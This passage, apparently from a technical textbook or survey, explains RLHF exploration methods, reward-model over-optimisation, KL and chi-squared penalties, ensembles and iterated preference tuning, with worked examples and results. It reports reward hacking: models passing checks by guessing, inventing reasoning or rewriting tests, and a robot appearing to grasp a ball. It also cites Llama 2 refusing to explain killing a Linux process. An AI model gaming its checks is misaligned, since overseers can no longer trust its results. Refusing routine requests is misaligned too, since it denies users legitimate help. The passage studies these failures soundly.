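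A new label is more useful when the ensemble's members disagree than when they all predict an even split. If every member predicts that 50% of people will choose B over C, people are probably divided, and another label adds little. If half the members predict 20% and the other half predict 80%, the average is also 50%, but a label will help show which half is right.

In the experiment, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and a simulated judge built on the larger Gemini Pro compared the two chosen from them. The judge's labels trained an ensemble of ten small reward models, while the language model stayed fixed. At test time, the system generated 100 responses and returned the one with the highest score. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to match the quality that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

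Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information whether or not that information helped find the best response. For example, it might use labels to measure exactly how bad a poor response is.

They also tried a method that favours responses with high predicted rewards but ignores uncertainty. For one prompt, the judge preferred the response double Thompson sampling found to the one this method settled on, by 57.5% to 42.5%. The ensemble's average prediction was also wrong for a time, but its members' predictions still differed, so double Thompson sampling kept testing both responses and corrected the mistake.

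### Efficient exploration at scale

Asghari and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers, ran a larger test in which the language model was also updated. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics, and each got one label. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, then chose one at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

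The team compared four versions of RLHF:

| Version | Source of the responses | When training happens | How it picks the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | Two random samples |
| Periodic | Latest model | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Two random samples |
| Online | Latest model | After every 64 labels | Two at random from 16 samples |
| Information-directed | Latest model | After every 64 labels | The pair from 16 samples with the most disagreement |

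The information-directed version adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each network combines a fixed random part with a trained part. The fixed parts keep the networks' predictions different until training on enough labels makes them similar.

The selected pairs tended to differ in substance. For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The model would have learned almost nothing about how to answer the question from a label on the second pair.

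The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from the whole method, including online training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better pairs. The periodic and online versions also did much better than the offline one.

This version's success is a little surprising, because it picks pairs the same way as infomax, which fell behind in the 2024 experiment. It may have done better because the policy now improves during training, so its 16 samples include fewer poor responses for the algorithm to waste labels on.

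Online training only worked this well after the team solved a stability problem. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Stopping early or using a lower learning rate helped, but produced weaker models. The policy's updates weight each response by p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other response in the pair. If p is 0.8 for one response, the weights are +0.3 and −0.3. The team fixed the instability by adding a small positive number to both weights, which they call an "affirmative nudge". Adding 0.05, for example, would change these weights to +0.35 and −0.25.

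The experiment shows that the nudge prevents the collapse but doesn't explain why. The nudge may limit something like likelihood displacement, because a net upward push keeps more probability on responses the policy already gives.

The simulation was also an easy case in some ways. The judge's preferences never changed, and they exactly followed the Bradley-Terry formula on which the reward model was based. The same judge graded the final models, so the result measures how quickly the method learns this judge's preferences. Real people are less consistent, and the saving could be smaller with them.

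The paper's 1,000-fold reduction in labels is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each version's win rates and extended both curves. From these, they predict that the information-directed version would do as well with 1 million labels as offline RLHF would with 1 billion. But the offline runs stopped at 200,000 labels, so the offline curve would have to hold up to 5,000 times that number.

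### Responses the model never produces

All the methods that pick pairs from an ensemble's predictions can only choose among responses that the model has generated. A response with a probability of 0.0001 has a 1% chance of being among 100 samples and a 0.16% chance of being among 16. Asghari and colleagues also sampled each token from the five most likely ones, so a response that needed a less likely token at any point could never appear.

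A bonus like XPO's can change what the model generates, and its theorem doesn't require good coverage from the reference model. But the theorem is about the number of labels needed, not the amount of computation, and in practice the starting model's coverage still limits what exploration can find. If the only good response has a probability of one in a billion, an algorithm that finds responses by sampling would need about a billion samples to come across it, even though people might recognise it immediately. Making common responses less likely doesn't help much, because nearly all the other possible strings of tokens are worse.

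Repeated tuning can extend this limit if there are intermediate steps. A model that never writes a warm answer might sometimes write a slightly less blunt one. If people prefer it, the next policy gives such answers more often, and some of those will be warmer. After a few rounds, a response that once had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing may be common enough to sample. This doesn't work when there is no partial improvement for people to reward, as with a puzzle whose wrong answers all look equally wrong.

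Developers can also supply the missing responses themselves. They can fine-tune the model on good examples before preference tuning, or include responses from people or a stronger model in the pairs. XPO's guarantee holds whether the second response in each pair comes from the reference model or any other fixed source, such as a stronger model.

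## Over-optimisation within one round of tuning

Once the labels for a round have been collected, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it. The policy moves towards the responses that score highest, including any whose scores are too high. Researchers call the learned score the *proxy reward* and call the judgment it stands in for the *gold reward*.

Suppose instead that the presenter's response C is warm but tells the user not to bother preparing, so its gold reward is −1. The reward model scores A and B correctly, at 0 and 1, but still gives C a 2.

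| | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| Average gold reward | 0.10 | −0.24 | −0.95 |

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Here it starts immediately, because C is common and its score is badly wrong. If the overrated response is rare, the gold reward usually rises first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reference model produces two reasonable responses 49% of the time each and a bad one 2% of the time. With those probabilities for A, B and C, the presenter's example becomes:

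| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Average gold reward | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.49 | −0.38 |

At first, tuning mostly replaces A with B, which is a real improvement. Once A is rare, the only way to raise the proxy reward much further is to replace B with C. In general, a small decrease in β raises the gold reward if it is positively correlated with the proxy reward across the policy's current responses, and lowers it if the correlation is negative. A reward model can therefore look accurate on the reference model's responses and still make the policy worse later in tuning. In a simulation in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses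 dropped towards 50%, which is chance, as the policy moved away from the SFT model.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly and does no harm. Depending on the reward model's errors, the gold reward can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

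### Overfitting, programmed checks and regret

A reward model overfits when it predicts its training pairs better than new pairs of the same kind, which developers can detect with held-out pairs. A reward model that passes this test can still cause over-optimisation, because the tuned policy gives responses of a different kind. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe this problem as counterfactual, because the labels record how people judged existing responses but not how they would judge the ones the policy might give instead.

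*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term *reward hacking* for any case in which a model raises a proxy reward at the expense of the real goal, including when a program checks the answers. A program applies the same test however far the policy moves, so it doesn't have to extrapolate, but it checks only part of the task. A model may pass by guessing the answer, inventing the reasoning or rewriting the test. Developers have to fix the check itself, because more preference labels wouldn't help.

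A reward model can also predict people's choices correctly and still produce a model they regret. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. The judges preferred what they saw. Similarly, Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Lambert argues that it is wrong to blame the training method for such refusals, because the developers' data guidelines also determined the balance between safety and helpfulness. Simulations can't detect this kind of failure, since they treat the gold reward as correct by definition.

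### The 2022 scaling laws

To find where the gold reward peaks, researchers need to measure it many times during training, which would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead simulated the human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which labelled 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to supply the proxy reward.

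The researchers optimised this proxy by reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They also used *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence between the returned responses and the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

Gao and colleagues found a simple curve for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is

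d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how quickly errors offset that rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and the curve then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

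With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve for reinforcement learning gives these gains:

| KL divergence (nats) | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0 |

The gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1, which is 1.5 here, so the KL divergence is e³, or about 20 nats. It falls back to zero where log d = a/b, at a KL divergence of e⁵, or about 148 nats. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before tuning. The peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gain there to 2.24.

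In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller *b*, while *a* hardly changed for reinforcement learning. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels were barely better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors in the scores can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting responses with a proxy reward 1 point higher then raises the gold reward by half a point on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. For it to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the labelled data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers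 higher and keeps doing so after they have become too long. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to errors like this.

The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with rewards from a grading rubric, then tested it on a different medical benchmark. The policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. A later section covers Meta's failed version 12, a case from deployed chatbots.

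### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO over-optimises in much the same way, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried DPO, IPO and a third offline method, SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rates served as the gold reward.

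As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. With small β, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. IPO was less prone to decline than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it got little or no worse. This fits the theory, because IPO gives each pair a finite target.

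In DPO, the implicit reward takes the place of the proxy. The labels don't determine this reward for responses outside the pairs, so the policy can shift probability to such a response without raising the loss.

Developers can't detect the decline from DPO's own training statistics. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs. The loss was a similarly poor guide to the win rate. Developers therefore have to generate responses during training and have someone judge them.

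### How much optimisation the labels support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The theory assumes that each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so its responses are average.

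The proof sets two limits on the gain. The first comes from the KL budget. A general inequality for KL divergence gives, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which an average of 2pM at most are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only an average reward. The policy can't do better than choosing the best relevant response that people have compared. The best of N independent normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Putting the two limits together,

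gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where the 1 allows for falling back on an average response. The paper also constructs a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, ranks them, and uses the ranking to choose among the relevant ones.

The KL budget should therefore be about log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one brings no further gain. Ten times as many labels raise this budget by only log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If p is 1%, for example, 100,000 comparisons support 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons support 9.9 nats and a gain of at most 4.5σ, which is only 14% higher.

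To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on different numbers of its labels (M), from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model, they tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest model size, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results were similar when they reweighted the samples according to the formula for RLHF's optimum.

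This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest model, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, at 99.0%, although √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger models. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of labels increased, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

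Developers also can't use log(pM) directly as a KL limit for PPO, because Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, and reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling. The theorem doesn't predict that the gold reward will fall once the budget is too large. In the theory, a response that nobody has compared is average, so extra optimisation is merely useless. It becomes harmful when the reward model overrates bad responses, as it does with C.

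### KL penalties and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to move the policy less, either by stopping training early or by increasing β, the weight of the KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, both methods had the same effect on the gold reward, which depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, so both claims may be right in different cases.

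Training with a penalty still requires choosing a stopping point. When Ono and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise, its gold reward peaked at around 100 nats and then declined with β = 0.01, and it collapsed with β = 0.001.

The proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so developers need another measurement to find where the peak is. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This check needs no new labels, but it misses any mistake that both reward models share. Asking people to compare the policy's latest responses is more reliable, and developers can also use these comparisons to retrain the reward model before the next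 round.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no KL penalty is strong enough to prevent over-optimisation when the reward error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the probability that one of the reference model's responses scores above x is 1/x², and the highest scores are all mistakes. About one response in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.08 nats. Only one response in a trillion scores above 1 million, but the policy needs to give such responses just once in 100,000 to gain at least 10, and the KL divergence is then 0.00015 nats.

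A policy can raise its proxy reward without limit through rare responses with ever more extreme scores, even as its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero. No value of β prevents this. Nearly all the policy's responses are still the same as the reference model's, so on average they are no better.

*Light-tailed* errors don't have this problem. If the probability of scoring above x were exp(−x), the policy in the first case would need a KL divergence of about 10 nats to gain 10 points, and aiming for more extreme scores would not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β can raise the gold reward without limit. Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, and without independence, light tails don't rule out over-optimisation. In the presenter's example, the scores have a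 small range, so their tails are as light as possible, but the largest error belongs to the worst response.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token strings that this reward model would score extremely highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Future reward models could be heavy-tailed, but developers can rule this out by clipping the scores to a fixed range. Training might also not find the policies in the proof, because it would first have to sample extremely rare responses.

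### Ensembles and pessimism

*Pessimism* means lowering a response's score when the evidence for it is weak. Within a round, no new labels arrive to correct a mistake, so it is safer to assume that an uncertain response is bad. The optimistic bonuses in the previous section do the opposite, which makes sense when people will judge the responses that the policy tries.

As in active exploration, developers can measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores. Suppose three reward models all give B a score of 1, but give C scores of 6, −1 and −1. Averaging gives C 1.33, so one faulty reward model makes C look best. Taking the lowest score gives C −1, which is below B's score. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple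 of 0.1, C's score is 0.24, also below B's.

None of these methods helps if every member makes the same mistake. If all three reward models give C a 2, there is no disagreement to penalise. Members trained on the same data can easily all give higher scores for superficial features such as length.

Ensembles also take more memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Ono and colleagues propose another method, SignCert-PO, which calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. If a small change is enough, SignCert-PO gives the response less weight or even reverses its update.

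Ono and colleagues compared these methods with Dr. GRPO without any extra protection, and with BSPO, which modifies the reward model's training. The judge was either a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. The table gives win rates against human-written responses:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
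|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On the instruction-following tests, unprotected training left both models worse than before. The ensemble reduced this damage but did worse than unprotected training on every summarisation test. Its three reward models were each smaller than the single reward model used in the other methods, which kept the total size similar, but larger ones didn't help with Pythia 1B.

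SignCert-PO did best in five of the six tests and added almost no training time. Its advantage was greatest when the reward model was trained on few labels. However, the researchers chose every method's settings using the gold judge's win rates. Developers who rely on human judgments can't test so many settings, so they might benefit less.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another option is to penalise large changes in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. Apart from constants, the *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio π/π_ref rather than its logarithm, so it grows much faster when a very rare response becomes common.

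In the original example, the optimum with β = 0.25 raises the probability of C from 20% to 97%. The KL divergence is 1.47 nats, and the average ratio is 4.7. In the earlier case, where a response's probability rises from one in a billion to 27%, the KL divergence is about 5 nats, and the average ratio is 73 million.

Huang and colleagues add this penalty to DPO by changing one line. In their method, χPO, the implicit reward is

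β(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref))

instead of just the logarithm. To raise a response's implicit reward by 10β, DPO has to make it about 22,000 times as likely as it was in the reference model. χPO has to make it only about 9 times as likely. The same labels therefore lead to much smaller increases.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Given enough labels, χPO also can't end up much worse than the reference model. DPO lacks this guarantee because its errors depend on the worst-covered policy it might choose. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general.

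They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO isn't enough to give this guarantee for realistic language models. The term can still help in particular cases, as it prevented the drop in refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

The drawback of χPO is that it penalises rare responses whether or not they are good, so even an excellent one-in-a-billion response would stay rare. Only new labels can show whether such a response is good.

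### Length correction

Reward models often favour long answers, so developers sometimes subtract a penalty for length. This fixes one known error but leaves the others. Rafailov and colleagues tried a length penalty with DPO on their 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. At low KL divergences, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the one trained without it.

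Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to make the reward model less dependent on superficial features in general. Their reward model describes each response with a small number of non-negative factors, and training pushes the weights of unhelpful factors towards zero. They tested it on pairs built so that the worse response was longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs, though nothing in its training referred to length.

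Duan and colleagues then used this kind of reward model to tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses from the tuned and untuned models. On average, they preferred the tuned model's response 51% of the time and the untuned model's 31% of the time, with ties in the rest. This suggests that the tuning helped, but the experts didn't compare the tuned model with one tuned on an ordinary reward model, so the lower correlation with length may explain little of the improvement.

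## What repeated rounds do to over-optimisation and variety

New labels can correct the mistakes that a policy exploited in the previous round. But each round also adds optimisation, which can move the policy further even if people's preferences stay the same and the labels contain nothing new. How far it moves depends largely on the reference model.

### Replacing the reference model each round

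Many developers use the latest policy as the reference model for the next round, a step known as a *reference reset*. Suppose the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, and the second does the same to the result. After T rounds,

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(T r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference model and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/T, a result that *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves for a similar procedure. In the presenter's original example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, four rounds with β = 1 therefore give C 97% of the time, just as one round with β = 0.25 does:

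| Rounds with β = 1 | A | B | C | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 0.02 | 1.47 |

Developers who measure only the divergence within each round will underestimate the total change. The divergences from the four rounds add up to 0.58 nats, but the final policy is 1.47 nats from the original model.

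If the reference model stays fixed, repeating rounds does not change the optimum. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) therefore uses the choice of reference to set the strength of regularisation. A fixed reference keeps the policy near the original model, while resetting the reference each round limits only how far the policy moves in that round. Developers who want resets without the extra optimisation can raise β, since four rounds with resets at β = 4 have the same optimum as one round at β = 1.

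Resets can make a safe penalty unsafe. In the earlier example with a rare, overrated C, one round with β = 1 raised the average gold reward. A second round with the same reward model would undo most of that gain, and after four rounds the average would be −0.38.

New labels can prevent this, because tuning makes the overrated response more common and judges see it more often. C appears in about 4% of pairs sampled from the original model and 14% after one round, so the next reward model is more likely to score it correctly.

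But correcting the reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. When developers change the reward model between rounds and reset the reference, the rewards in the exponent add up, including the mistaken ones. Suppose C starts at 20%, the first reward model gives it a 2, and the second gives it its true reward of −1. With β = 1, the first round raises C to 53%, and the second lowers it only to 17%. Training the original model with the corrected rewards would have lowered C to 5%.

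### Why developers reset anyway

Resetting the reference model can make training work better. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), which presents a model that describes videos, reports that a round of DPO stopped improving the model after about 1,000 steps. The paper suggests that the policy had moved too far from the reference model for pairs sampled from that reference to guide it, so its training method updates the reference periodically.

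Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, identify a different problem, which can occur even when the reward is correct. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, and another good response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%. The remaining 20% is spread over many bad responses with a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.74. If each response has its own adjustable score, the policy gradient raises that score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is about 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.10 for the other good one. The other good response's score rises so much faster that the best response becomes less likely at first, even though the average reward goes up.

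Huang and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet training makes that response so rare that recovery takes exponentially many steps. They call this *coverage collapse* and prove that it can happen with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the starting model. A strong penalty with regular resets avoids it. Each reset creates a new problem whose optimum is nearby and easy to reach, and each optimum makes the best response more likely relative to all the others. But if the reward model overrates a bad response, resets also make that response easier to reach.

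Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested resets with an imperfect reward model that they never retrained. A larger reward model judged the policies' summaries against reference summaries, giving these win rates:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
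| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO with resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| Dr. GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Dr. GRPO with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets helped three of the four models trained by reinforcement learning and made little difference to DPO. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets did better than any fixed β. They also did better than a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β over time, even though that schedule had the same sequence of optima.

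The formula for the optimum therefore leaves out something about how training reaches it. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that training for a while after the reward levels off moves the policy to a "flat" region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. In their measurements, the reward model was also more accurate there. Resets don't always help, though. On general instructions, they gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three sizes of Qwen model, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty. Resets also took many more training steps.

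### Four rounds of RLHF with new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines what happens when developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model each round. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between them in place of a person. A new proxy reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, learned from these choices. The policy then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Most settings used eight random seeds, and one used four.

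The experiments used a β of 0.0001, so moving 200 nats from the reference reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. This weak penalty made over-optimisation easy to see. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the SFT model each round kept positive gold scores even at high divergences.

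Wolf and colleagues compared three design choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | The latest round's labels, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or all the labels pooled |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from every round's reward model, or one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The original SFT model, the latest policy, or a mixture of the latest policy and its own starting point |

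Pooling all the labels and restarting from the SFT model worked best, and the advantage of pooling was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. An equal-sized sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so most of the advantage probably came from having more labels rather than from mixing old and new ones. By the fourth round, the pooled set had 4,000 pairs and the others had only 1,000, very few for a reward model. Developers who collect tens of thousands of pairs per round may therefore gain less from pooling. Pooling also assumes that the old labels are still right, which may be false if preferences have changed.

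Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their parameters clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did considerably better, and approached the results of pooling by the fourth round. But both methods require developers to run every old reward model during training.

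Starting each round from the latest policy gave the worst results. The policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same sampled labels but restarted from the SFT model improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to falling *entropy*, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are. A policy that nearly always gives the same kind of bad answer rarely produces a better one to learn from, even if the new reward model would score the better answer highly. The change of reference model probably had little effect, because the KL penalty was so weak.

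Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters did better on average and improved steadily, but it couldn't recover runs that had over-optimised badly. Restarting from the SFT model also has drawbacks, since it discards the policy's earlier progress and limits how far the policy can eventually move. Bai and colleagues had also restarted from their SFT model each round.

Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. *ImProver 2* (2026) found a similar plateau in a very different task, rewriting formal mathematical proofs. One measure of quality peaked in the second round of preference tuning and two others in the third, after which results levelled off or got worse. The paper attributes this to the model having already learned the most common and useful rewrites.

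Two experiments aren't enough to show that three rounds is a general limit. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, few labels and a single simulated judge whose preferences never changed, and some of their comparisons came out differently with larger reward models. Their evidence for restarting is stronger than their evidence for any particular number of rounds, because continued training failed for a reason that could also apply to large models. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides some support for restarting from a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When each cycle of DPO started from the original model, neither of two traits, "lucky" and "misanthropy", grew stronger over the cycles.

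### Collapse under consistent preferences

Chen and colleagues, who showed that IPO can rank responses in the wrong order, also analysed what happens when developers repeat IPO or DPO many times. For IPO, the policy after the next round is

π_next(y) ∝ ref(y) exp(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is y's average win rate against the sampled responses. Two settings describe how the current policy affects the next round. The first, α, says how closely the reference follows the current policy π:

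ref(y) ∝ π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α)

With α = 0, the reference is always the original model, and with α = 1, it is reset every round. The second setting, λ, is the fraction of compared responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which the original model gives equally often, and 70% of people prefer A. A response compared with a copy of itself wins half the time by definition, so A wins 50% of the time against A and 70% against B, while B wins 30% against A and 50% against B. A's average win rate is therefore 0.2 higher than B's, whatever the mix of A and B in the samples. With β = 0.2, each round multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.72.

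DPO uses the log-odds of the preference instead. With β = 1, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the reference is reset every round, A's share grows as follows:

| Rounds | IPO, β = 0.2 | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

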